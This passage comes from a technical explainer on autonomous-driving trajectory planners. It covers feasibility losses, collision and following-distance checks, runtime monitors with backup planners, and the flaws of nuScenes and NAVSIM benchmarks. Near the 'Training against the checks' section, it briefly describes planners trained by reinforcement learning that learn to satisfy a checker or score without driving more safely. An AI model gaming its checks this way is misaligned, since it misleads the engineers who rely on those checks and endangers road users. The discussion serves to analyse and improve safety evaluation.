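Another drawback is that errors accumulate. If acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.1 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is:

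½ × 0.1 × t²

A constant acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared shifts the car's position along its path by 0.45 metres after 3 seconds and 2.05 metres after 6.4 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a curvature error of 0.001 per metre shifts the car sideways by the same amounts, enough to put it well out of its lane by 6.4 seconds. The trajectory would still be smooth and pass every check in this section. Frequent replanning limits how far the error grows.

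### StyleVLA: making the numbers agree

The training loss can also account for physics. In *StyleVLA*, Gao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM to plan in a requested style, such as comfortable or sporty. For each half-second, the model writes two coordinates, speed, acceleration and heading as text. Its training examples came from a conventional planner that discards any trajectory exceeding its limits on acceleration, curvature or yaw rate, so the model learned from feasible ones.

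The five values can contradict one another. A model might write a speed of 10 metres per second and then put the next waypoint 2 metres away. The kinematic loss penalises this by calculating where the car should be next from its current state:

x̃ = x + vΔt cos θ + ½aΔt² cos θ

ỹ = y + vΔt sin θ + ½aΔt² sin θ

The loss is the squared distance between this position and the next one predicted. It doesn't use the recorded path at all.

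During training, this loss applies to a small extra regression head and influences the language model only indirectly. The head is not used during driving. The language model then writes the trajectory by itself, and nothing forces the numbers it writes to agree.

Gao and colleagues tested the losses one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter model. With ordinary text training, plans were on average 1.47 metres from the reference trajectory, and 29.0% of plans had an average distance within 1 metre. Adding the regression head improved these figures to 1.21 metres and 32.1%, and adding the kinematic loss improved them to 1.17 metres and 33.2%. Most of the gain came from the regression head. These results measure closeness to the reference more than whether a car could follow the plan.

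The 4-billion-parameter StyleVLA model scored 0.55 overall with overhead images and 0.51 with camera views, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Pro, which had no such training, scored 0.32 and 0.35. However, the agreement between position, speed and heading makes up only 6% of this score. On that measure, StyleVLA's average errors were 0.08 metres with overhead images and 0.11 with camera views, and Gemini's were 0.11 and 0.06. StyleVLA planned much closer to the reference trajectories, but its positions, speeds and headings did not match one another more reliably than Gemini's.

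The measure also has a flaw. It assumes that the car travels in a straight line for each half-second, so a car that turns correctly appears to be in the wrong place, by about:

½ × a_lat × Δt²

At the tightest point of GPT-Driver's turn, this is 0.25 metres, several times StyleVLA's average error. A loss based on this formula slightly discourages sharp turns, even ones a car could make. Using the average heading over each step, as *Alpamayo-R1* in effect does, would remove most of the problem.

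### FeaXDrive: curvature and the edge of the road

FeaXDrive applies the curvature limit to the trajectory itself. It uses a VLM to interpret the scene and a diffusion head to plan. Diffusion planners commonly predict the noise in a trajectory, and noise has no meaningful curvature. FeaXDrive instead predicts the finished trajectory at every step of the refinement, so the training procedure can calculate its curvature and penalise any excess:

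L_cur = (1/H) Σ max(|κᵢ| − κ_max, 0)²

H is the number of waypoints. The penalty is zero for a path within the limit, so it doesn't push the model to drive straighter than necessary.

The other part of FeaXDrive keeps the car on the drivable area, the road surface where it can legally and physically drive. Planners often fail by leaving it. Wang and colleagues examined the NAVSIM scenes in which two earlier diffusion planners scored zero. The car had left the drivable area in 69% of these scenes for the first planner and 57% for the second, and it was at fault in a collision in 32% and 45%, respectively.

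The correction works in four steps, which the planner repeats each time it refines the trajectory:

1. It uses a detailed map to calculate the distance from any point to the edge of the drivable area, with negative values outside it.
2. It places a rectangle the size of the car at each waypoint and looks up the distance for all four corners. A corner can cross a kerb while the centre of the car is still on the road.
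3. If a corner is outside or too close to the edge, it calculates which small change in position and heading would bring the car back.
4. It makes that change and continues refining from the corrected trajectory.

This table shows the share of NAVSIM test cases in which each version broke a limit, and its overall NAVSIM score. The last two rows show alternative ways of finishing the training.

| Version | Curvature violations | Drivable-area violations | NAVSIM score |
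|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting noise | 11.36% | 6.16% | 85.32 |
| Predicting the trajectory | 7.51% | 5.42% | 86.56 |
| With curvature training | 0.13% | 5.06% | 86.57 |
| With drivable-area correction too | 0.88% | 2.54% | 88.75 |
| Then reinforcement learning for the score alone | 5.79% | 1.72% | 90.56 |
| Or for the score and curvature | 2.40% | 1.69% | 90.00 |

Curvature training removed almost all of the curvature violations but raised the NAVSIM score by only 0.01 points, so a planner can become much more feasible with almost no change in its score. Reinforcement learning for the score alone raised it by 1.8 points but made curvature violations more than six times as common. In ReCogDrive, an earlier planner with the same VLM, violations also rose after reinforcement learning, from 8.05% to 15.5%, while the score rose from 86.8 to 90.5.

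The two kinds of feasibility can also conflict. The drivable-area correction raised curvature violations from 0.13% to 0.88%, presumably because pushing some waypoints away from a kerb bends the path.

Wang and colleagues trained and tested FeaXDrive with the same curvature formula and the same limit, so the 0.13% shows that the model learned to satisfy this particular check. The correction relies on a detailed map while the car is driving. If that map is out of date or the car misjudges its position on it, the correction could push the plan towards the wrong edge. The correction takes little computing time, about 20 of the planner's 349 milliseconds.

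### When the controller hides the fault

The controller that follows the trajectory can deal with some of these problems. If the waypoints wobble by a centimetre or two, the car is too heavy to follow every wobble, and the controller steers through the middle. This is harmless, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* mentions such smoothing as normal practice.

Simulators do something similar. nuPlan tracks the planned path with a standard controller called a linear quadratic regulator and models the car with the bicycle model. Karnchanachari and colleagues require a controller partly to prevent planners from exploiting physically impossible movements. But nuPlan also offers "perfect tracking", which removes that protection by moving the car exactly along the submitted positions. NAVSIM uses the same kind of regulator and bicycle model to simulate driving each 4-second plan before scoring it.

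As a result, NAVSIM's comfort score measures the motion the controller produces from the plan. Dauner and colleagues found that every planner in their main comparison scored between 99.8% and 100% for comfort, while the human drivers scored 99.9%. They concluded that planners learn smooth driving naturally by imitating people. That may be partly true, but the controller probably accounts for some of the smoothness, since ReCogDrive scored 100% for comfort even when 15.5% of its plans broke the curvature limit.

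Smoothing a plan is dangerous when avoiding a collision depends on a manoeuvre the car can't perform. Suppose a car is moving at 15 metres per second and a stopped van is 10 metres ahead. The model plans to stop within one second, which would take 7.5 metres and require braking at 15 metres per second squared. A collision check on the waypoints finds no overlap. But if the tyres can provide only 8 metres per second squared, then even if the controller brakes as hard as possible, the car needs 14 metres to stop and hits the van at about 8 metres per second.

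Simulating the controller first and then checking the path the car would actually drive catches this error. The distance between that path and the plan is also worth recording. A gap of a few centimetres suggests harmless noise, while one of several metres means the model planned something the car can't do, even if the simulated drive ended safely.

The check should cover the whole plan, including the part the car will never drive. A plan can keep the car's speed constant at first and leave impossibly hard braking to the final second. The car drives only the first fraction of a second, which is smooth, and then receives a new plan that delays the braking again. A check of only the driven parts would find nothing wrong until the car was too close to stop.

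## How is an unsafe trajectory caught before it is driven?

A trajectory that a car can physically follow may still hit a pedestrian. Before the car follows a new trajectory, a program checks it against the other road users, the map and the traffic rules. Most of these checks are simple geometry. Predicting what other people will do is harder, and so is deciding what the car should do instead when a trajectory fails a check.

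### The basic scene checks

The most direct check is for overlap between the car and other road users. The program places a rectangle the size of the car at each waypoint, and another rectangle where it predicts each road user will be at that time. If the car's rectangle touches another, the plan fails. This check can be wrong if a prediction is wrong. For example, a pedestrian predicted to stay on the kerb can be well into the lane 2 seconds later. A second check rejects any plan in which a corner of the car leaves the drivable area, using the same distances to the road edge as FeaXDrive.

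Some plans avoid a collision but come too close to one. Time to collision measures this for two vehicles in the same lane:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. But if both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even when they are only 5 metres apart. If the car in front then brakes hard, the one behind has almost no time to respond.

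Dividing the gap by the following car's speed avoids this problem. The result, called time headway, is a third of a second in this example. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for NVIDIA's Alpamayo, including one based on time headway. Each time the model returns a trajectory, this monitor marks out the area that the car could reach in the next 2 seconds.

### What happens between the waypoints

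A program that checks only the waypoints can miss a collision between them. Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long, travels at 15 metres per second and has waypoints half a second apart. It moves 7.5 metres from one waypoint to the next, which leaves 3 metres of unchecked road between the areas the car occupies at the two waypoints. A pedestrian standing in the lane fits into that gap, and so does a car stopped sideways, which takes up only about 1.8 metres along the lane.

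If the pedestrian is half a metre deep and could be anywhere along the path, the check misses a third of these collisions. When two such cars approach each other at 15 metres per second, it misses 40% of head-on collisions, because the cars get 15 metres closer between checks but their outlines overlap for only 9 of those metres.

To catch collisions between waypoints, the checker fills in the positions of the car and other road users there. At ten checks per second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves only 1.5 metres between checks, so the rectangles that mark its successive positions overlap. Straight lines between waypoints cut the corner in a bend, but with waypoints half a second apart and a lateral acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the error is only about 6 centimetres.

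### A rule for following distance

A checker must also allow for the car in front behaving unexpectedly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted an alternative to proving safety by test mileage. Their target was one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. Testing for that would take about 30 billion miles and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Even then, a system that crashes on average once in N hours has about a 37% chance of completing an N-hour test without a crash.

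RSS defines a safe distance through a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The distance is safe if they don't collide:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is its guaranteed braking, and B is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

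Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

1. During the response time, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.4 = 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 metres per second.
2. It then needs 16.5² / 8 = 34.0 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 15² / 16 = 14.1 metres.
4. The safe distance is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres.

A plan to follow 20 metres behind at a steady 15 metres per second would therefore fail, even though it passes the overlap check and the time to collision is infinite.

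When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or reverse. The proof works because the car starts to respond as soon as the distance becomes unsafe, when it still has just enough room. A program can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit.

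The result depends heavily on the assumed values:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 42.9 m |
| Own braking of 8 m/s² | 10.8 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 41.9 m |

The last row is the most cautious assumption possible, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that it would make normal traffic flow impossible. They want regulators to set the values. The second row matters for VLMs because a slow model lengthens the response time unless a faster system can brake independently of the model.

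The full model also covers cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. The aim is that the car never causes a crash, but other vehicles can still hit it, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway and can't get out of the way.

### Choosing another candidate

If a planner produces several trajectories, the system can discard one that fails a check and drive another. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, DrivoR, which uses no language model. It produces 64 candidate trajectories from four camera images. Training corrects only the candidate closest to the human driver's path, so the others can differ.

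A second network scores each candidate trajectory for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, progress and other qualities. It can't calculate these scores exactly on the road, because they depend on where other cars will go. It learns to predict them by training on recordings, where a program can calculate the correct scores from what happened next.

DrivoR scored 80.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM's validation data with a single candidate trajectory, 87.6 with 8 and 90.0 with 64. Using 128 brought no further gain. Part of the improvement probably comes from not having to average different manoeuvres into one path, rather than from the scorer.

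Using separate networks to generate and score the trajectories helped. The result fell to 84.7 when one network did both. Kirby and colleagues found that the generating network relied on the front camera even for left turns, while the scoring network also used the left or rear camera when the manoeuvre or the risk of collision required it.

The whole planner takes 110 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.7 metres. Engineers can make it more cautious without retraining by giving the safety scores more weight. But the final version still scored 99.0 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so about one test scene in a hundred ended in one. Choosing among candidates can't help when all of them are unsafe, so a system needs some other response for those cases, such as braking.

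Newer planners have adopted the same design. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) builds on DrivoR and changes how it evaluates risk. *SWIFT* (2026) combines a slow model with a fast one and selects a candidate with a scorer of only 5.2 million parameters. The scorer is small because it reuses features the rest of the system has already computed and so doesn't need its own image encoder.

### Moving a trajectory

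He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVer*, correct a single trajectory instead of choosing among several. Their 34-million-parameter network works with different planners. One part estimates how likely the plan is to need correction. If the estimate exceeds 0.75, another part gives a direction û, and the system shifts the plan:

new plan = old plan + 0.5 û

In training, û has a length of one across all the positions and headings in the plan. If the shift is spread evenly over eight waypoints, each moves by at most 18 centimetres. That can give a parked van slightly more room, but it can't change a plan to keep driving into a plan to stop.

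He et al. tested DriveVer on four planners. AdaThinkDrive and ELF-VLA are VLAs. Each cell gives the NAVSIM score without DriveVer, then the score with it. Higher scores are better.

| Planner | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 89.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 94.7 → 94.2 | 82.2 → 84.1 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 → 93.8 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 90.0 → 90.1 |
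| AdaThinkDrive | 90.3 → 90.9 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 95.2 → 94.5 | 84.4 → 87.3 |
| ELF-VLA | 91.0 → 91.5 | 98.9 → 98.7 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 85.3 → 87.2 |

Most of the gain from DriveVer, which He and colleagues present as a safety verifier, comes from progress. All four planners scored slightly lower for time to collision, and both VLAs scored slightly lower for avoiding collisions. The drop of 0.2 points corresponds to only about 24 of the 12,000 test scenes. A likely reason for these results is that DriveVer learns to move plans towards the human driver's path, whether the original plan was dangerous or slow. It adds 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.2 metres.

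### Having the model look ahead

VLA-World, a 2-billion-parameter model presented by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, examines the consequences of its plan. It first describes the scene and predicts where the car will be in half a second. It then generates the predicted camera image from that position, reasons about the risks in the image, and writes a 3-second trajectory.

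On nuScenes, its average collision rate was 0.10%, compared with 0.17% for FSDrive, an earlier model that also generates a future image but doesn't reason about it in this way. Neither model received the ego status here. The validation set has 6,019 moments, so the difference amounts to about four moments.

The average L2 error was 0.30 metres. It rose to 0.68 metres without the generated image and to 0.85 metres without the reasoning, so both steps help the model match the human driver. These tests measured only L2 error and don't show whether either step prevents collisions.

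The generated image shows only the next half-second, so it may not show a danger that develops later in the plan. The image is also only 192 pixels wide, so with a camera that has a 70-degree view, a pedestrian 30 metres away would be about two pixels across.

Wang, Tang and colleagues give no timings. If the model used one token for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the image would take 96 tokens. At Alpamayo-R1's speed, that would take about 0.17 seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover about 2.5 metres in that time, before the model started reasoning about the image.

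### Refining the plan with a faster planner

In DriveVLM-Dual, from 2024, a fast planner refines the VLM's rough trajectory. Tian and colleagues tested the pair with three fast planners on nuScenes, which allows a direct comparison with each planner alone:

| Fast planner | Collision rate alone | With DriveVLM |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.31% | 0.20% |
| VAD | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| A small, simple network | 0.20% | 0.13% |

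DriveVLM alone had a collision rate of 0.27%, almost twice VAD's. Combining the two gave a lower rate than either had alone, but the improvement over VAD again amounts to only two or three moments in the validation set.

In the test car, the VLM and the fast planner ran on separate chips. The VLM took 410 milliseconds on average, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 6.2 metres in that time. The trajectory the fast planner receives is therefore always somewhat out of date. To compensate, SWIFT gives features from the latest camera images to both the part that generates candidates and the part that scores them.

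Refinement doesn't replace a safety check, because a fast planner that is a neural network can still return an unsafe trajectory.

### Handing over to a separate system

A stricter arrangement can take control away from the learned planner. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the standard version, the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller normally drives, and a simpler, verified one takes over when a monitor detects that safety is at risk.

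Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, tested this idea with a learned planner that is not a VLM. Their monitor surrounds each road user with a field of risk, which is highest at the centre and falls away like a bell curve:

risk = A · exp(−f / 2)

Here f grows with distance from the object, and A depends on the type of object. A is 4 for a high-risk car and 7 for a high-risk pedestrian. Written rules adjust the fields to the situation. For example, if an emergency vehicle is less than 20 metres from a junction, the car loses its right of way there. When the planned path is too risky, a conventional planner takes over and uses the same fields to find a safer one.

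Using a conventional planner as a backup reduced collisions by 89% in simulated scenarios where another vehicle, sometimes an emergency vehicle, ran a red light. The conventional planner drives less like a human, but Janssen and colleagues accept this in a backup. They avoided using a VLM as the backup because it might respond too slowly or hallucinate.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) applies the Simplex design to LMDrive, a VLA. Its monitor checks that the trajectory agrees with the navigation command and that the car doesn't get stuck. It doesn't measure distances to other vehicles, so a plan that follows the command could pass even if it would hit the vehicle ahead. The backup is the simulator's rule-based driver, which has access to the exact positions of all road users, and no real backup system has that information.

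The handover also has to happen early enough. At 15 metres per second, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 14.1 metres to stop, and a half-second delay adds 7.5 metres. If the monitor reacts only when a stationary obstacle is one second away, the car has 15 metres left but needs 21.6 to stop.

A monitor that reacts earlier will raise more false alarms. If it checks five plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand, it will raise a false alarm every 200 seconds on average. Hard braking each time would be dangerous in traffic, so the backup needs milder options.

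### Safety systems in production cars

Carmakers and robotaxi companies also pair a learned planner with a separate safety system. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, while "a parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA says the new S-Class uses the same combination.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate validation layer in the car that verifies the trajectories from the company's generative model. This layer also uses AI, and it monitors every trajectory the model proposes (Waymo, 2026). In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said one reason not to rely on a single model is that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate.

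Engineers can inspect a classical system's rules and predict when it will step in, but those rules cover only the situations the engineers anticipated. A learned validator may handle more situations, but it could share the planner's weaknesses, especially if both were trained on the same data.

### Training against the checks

Developers can also use the checks during training, so that fewer plans fail later. VLA-World's reinforcement learning samples eight answers for each scene, scores them by rule, and compares each score r with the group:

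advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. If six of the eight plans are safe and earn 1, while two hit something and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each safe plan then has an advantage of 0.58, and each plan that collides has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight plans are safe, the model learns nothing about collisions from that scene. When only one plan in a thousand ends in a collision, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain one, so developers need to seek out dangerous scenes.

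NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version trained without it.

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains a planner called ZTRS on rule-based scores instead of human driving. Kirby and colleagues compared it with DrivoR on a harder version of NAVSIM. On the original scenes, ZTRS scored higher for staying on the drivable area (97.6 vs. 95.1) but lower for progress (66.7 vs. 72.6). Their overall scores were almost equal, at 48.1 and 48.3.

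A model may learn to satisfy the checker without driving more safely. If the checker tests only waypoints half a second apart, a plan that passes through a pedestrian between two waypoints gets the same reward as a safe one. Reinforcement learning can then make such plans more common. FeaXDrive reports a related effect, in which training for the NAVSIM score alone made its plans break the curvature limit more often.

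When Kirby and colleagues also trained DrivoR towards a faster version of the human path, its score on the original NAVSIM rose from 90.0 to 90.6, but its score on the harder version fell from 39.4 to 37.8. The harder version had only seven scenes, so this is weak evidence, but it fits their explanation that the original benchmark rewards progress while the harder one requires caution.

VLA-World's training penalizes the model for moving too far from its imitation-trained version, which limits how much the model can exploit a flaw in the rewards. Developers can also test the finished planner with a checker they did not use to train it.

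### When the planner and the checker miss the same object

All these checks fail if the checker hasn't detected an object in the vehicle's path. DrivoR's scorer uses the same 64 scene tokens as the planner that produces the trajectories. If those tokens contain no trace of a cyclist, the planner may produce a path through the cyclist and the scorer may approve it. VLA-World's generated image has the same weakness, because a pedestrian the model missed in the real image will probably be missing from the generated one too.

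Janssen and colleagues' monitor got object positions from the learned planner's own detector. The simulator supplied exact speeds and the map, and identified the emergency vehicles. The 89% reduction in collisions is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would work when objects are missed.

Suppose the planner's perception misses one pedestrian in a thousand. A checker that uses the same perception misses the same pedestrian. If the checker has its own perception, with the same miss rate and independent errors, both miss only one pedestrian in a million. But darkness and rain affect both systems at once, so their errors are not independent. If the checker misses half of the pedestrians that the planner misses, the combined rate is one in two thousand, only half the rate without a checker.

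Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. This makes testing easier because each subsystem can be tested against a less demanding failure rate. If each has a dangerous failure in one hour out of about 32,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. For a camera-based VLM, a checker that uses lidar or radar would be closer to independent than a second network using the same images.

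A VLM can also check trajectories. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a VLM the front camera image with the planned trajectory drawn on it, so the monitor needs no object list or explicit forecast. Because the VLM may be overconfident, the method adjusts the VLM's answers to keep the chance of missing an unsafe trajectory below a limit the user sets. With a limit of 5%, up to one unsafe trajectory in twenty could still pass. Such guarantees generally depend on road situations resembling those used to calibrate the monitor, and the VLM can't warn of anything the front camera doesn't show.

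## How close are the trajectories to recorded human driving?

The safety checks in a car don't show whether its planner drives as well as a person. Researchers often rank planners with open-loop tests. Older tests measure how close a plan is to what the recorded driver did. Newer ones simulate the plan for a few seconds or compare it with trajectories that experts have rated.

### The nuScenes test

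Researchers built nuScenes to test object detection, and others later adopted it for planning. It contains about 40,000 labelled moments, half a second apart, and planners are usually tested on 6,019 of them. At each moment, the model plans six waypoints over 3 seconds. A program calculates the L2 error and the collision rate from the recorded positions of the driver's car and other objects.

nuScenes has no official planning measure, so research groups wrote their own. Two versions became common, named after the planners ST-P3 and UniAD. Mao and colleagues scored the same GPT-Driver output with both:

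| Protocol | L2 at 1 s | L2 at 2 s | L2 at 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 0.70 m | 0.44 m |
| UniAD | 0.27 m | 0.74 m | 1.52 m | 0.84 m |

The columns seem to mean different things in the two rows. In the UniAD protocol, the 3-second figure is the error at the 3-second waypoint. In the ST-P3 protocol, it is the average error over the six waypoints up to that time. Working backwards on this assumption gives errors of 0.13, 0.27, 0.46, 0.74, 1.08 and 1.52 metres at the six waypoints. These errors grow smoothly, which suggests the assumption is right.

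The ST-P3 protocol then averages three figures that are already averages. The first waypoint counts in all three and the last in only one, so their weights in the final result are:

first waypoint: ⅓ × (½ + ¼ + ⅙) = 0.31

last waypoint: ⅓ × ⅙ = 0.06

The easiest waypoint therefore counts 5.5 times as much as the hardest. The UniAD protocol weights the waypoints at 1, 2 and 3 seconds equally and leaves out the other three.

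Comparing errors measured under different protocols can make a planner look far better than it is. Under the UniAD protocol, GPT-Driver's error was 0.84 metres, 18% lower than UniAD's 1.03 metres. Under the ST-P3 protocol, GPT-Driver's error was 0.44 metres, slightly worse than the 0.37 metres of VAD, another planner of the time. Comparing GPT-Driver's ST-P3 figure with UniAD's 1.03 metres would wrongly suggest that GPT-Driver had less than half of UniAD's error.

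Collision rates have a similar problem. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) retested several driving VLAs with the same software. For the small version of OpenDriveVLA, it reproduced the published L2 error of 0.35 metres under the ST-P3 protocol, but got a collision rate of 0.12% instead of the published 0.09%. It counted collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, while the OpenDriveVLA paper doesn't specify which road users it counted.

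### Closer to the driver, but with more collisions

GPT-Driver's 2023 comparison with UniAD showed that a planner can be closer to the human path and still be less safe. This table breaks that result down by time, using the UniAD protocol for both planners.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Driver, L2 error | 0.27 m | 0.74 m | 1.52 m | 0.84 m |
| UniAD, L2 error | 0.48 m | 0.96 m | 1.65 m | 1.03 m |
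| GPT-Driver, collision rate | 0.07% | 0.15% | 1.10% | 0.44% |
| UniAD, collision rate | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.71% | 0.31% |

GPT-Driver's trajectories were closer than UniAD's to the human driver's recorded path at every time shown. The difference in collisions between the two comes almost entirely from the last waypoint. If the rates apply to all 6,019 test moments, about 66 of GPT-Driver's plans overlapped another object at 3 seconds, compared with about 43 of UniAD's.

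Mao and colleagues point out that the other planners adjusted their trajectories afterwards to reduce collisions, while GPT-Driver did not. This may explain UniAD's advantage, but it also supports the point that making a plan safer is a different task from making it more like the recording. EO, an older planner in the same comparison, had an L2 error of 1.60 metres, almost twice GPT-Driver's, but a collision rate of only 0.33%.

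### Why one recorded path is a poor standard

L2 error ignores the direction of a deviation. Suppose a driver passes a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare. A plan that runs half a metre closer to the van would hit it, while one that runs half a metre further away may be safe, but both have an L2 error of 0.5 metres.

The recording also shows only one of the choices a good driver could have made. If the driver waited behind a cyclist and the model plans to overtake safely, the plan may end 15 metres from the recorded position. A plan that stays close to the recorded path but clips the cyclist's wheel would score much better.

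Dauner and colleagues report in *NAVSIM* that about 75% of nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving, where a planner can do well by extending the car's past motion. They also report that most nuScenes planners receive a direction command taken from the end of the recorded human path, which reveals part of the path they are meant to predict.

Distance from the human path is also a poor guide to how well a planner drives in simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners in nuPlan and found almost no correlation between a planner's average distance from the recorded path and its score when it controlled the simulated car.

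### NAVSIM: scoring what the plan leads to

NAVSIM also uses recordings, but it scores the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the driver's path. The planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a 4-second trajectory. A tracking controller then follows this trajectory in simulation, and NAVSIM computes every part of the score, not only comfort, from the path the controller drives. Other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car.

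Each scene gets a score called PDMS, named after the Predictive Driver Model, an earlier rule-based planner:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't.
- EP is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely achieve.
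- TTC is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a threshold, and 1 otherwise.
- C is 1 if the drive stays within the comfort limits.

Results usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100. A plan that breaks no rule and makes 80% of the possible progress scores 91.7, but the same plan scores 0 if one corner of the car crosses the edge of the road.

The score therefore distinguishes harmless deviations from dangerous ones, but it can also change sharply between similar plans. Fu and colleagues generated six plans for every test scene. In 1.18% of scenes, one planner's best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other, but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

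Dauner and colleagues also dealt with the leak in the direction command. NAVSIM takes the command from the lane map instead of from the driver's path.

### What the human score means

The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set of about 12,000 scenes. They average 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress:

(5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8

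Almost all of the points the drivers lost were for progress, because they covered less ground than PDM-Closed could have. PDM-Closed is given exact information about the scene, so the lower score doesn't mean the drivers were too slow.

The perfect safety scores follow from how Dauner and colleagues chose the scenes. They removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, to exclude labelling errors and ensure that an acceptable solution existed. Any collision limits the score to 50, leaving the drivable area reduces it to 0, and failing the time-to-collision test limits it to 58, so they removed every scene in which the human failed one of these tests.

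They also removed scenes in which a car could score more than 80 by keeping its speed and heading. Together, the two filters raised the human average from 91 to 95 and lowered the constant-speed car's average from 79 to 22. The human score is a useful reference for these scenes, but it doesn't measure how safely people drive in general.

### Version 2

The second version of NAVSIM adds more rules. *SimWAM* (2026) gives its score, called EPDMS, as:

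EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC checks that the car drives in the right direction, TLC that it obeys traffic lights, and LK that it keeps to its lane. HC replaces the old comfort term and accounts for the car's recent motion. EC checks whether successive plans agree.

If the human driver also broke a rule in a scene, the planner loses no points for breaking it. This avoids penalizing a planner for reasonable actions such as briefly using the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can also excuse real mistakes, since people sometimes drive badly.

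Version 2 also tests whether the planner can continue from a position that the driver never reached:

1. The planner receives the real recording and plans 4 seconds, as before. Other vehicles now react to the car by following a simple rule.
2. The planner then receives artificial camera images from positions around the place where the human driver was after those 4 seconds. Cao and colleagues generate these images in advance from a 3D reconstruction of the scene.
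3. The planner makes a new 4-second plan from each position, and the program scores all of them.
4. The program averages these scores, giving more weight to positions near the place where the first plan ended.
5. It multiplies the result by the score of the first plan.

The weight of a position at distance d from the end of the first plan is:

w = exp(−d² / 0.2)

With distances in metres, a position half a metre from the exact spot counts 29% as much as one at that spot, and a position a metre away counts less than 1% as much.

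The artificial images seem good enough for this test, which is meant to measure the effect of shifting the position. A camera-based planner called LTF scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions. It scored 44.2 from the shifted positions, so the shift accounts for most of the loss.

A score from two 4-second stages also predicts performance on longer simulated drives better than a score from one stage. In the comparison of 83 planners, a straight-line fit to the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in simulated driving scores, compared with 70% for the single-stage score. Cao and colleagues have not shown that the two-stage score is linked to performance on real roads.

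The official version 2 test set, navhard, has 450 real starting points and 5,462 artificial ones. Some papers instead apply the new formula to the old navtest scenes in a single stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. *OSWAM* (2026), for example, lists a score of 90.3 for both its planner and the human drivers. But the human subscores in the same table work out to about 94 under the formula above, so the apparent tie means little.

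### Waymo's rated trajectories

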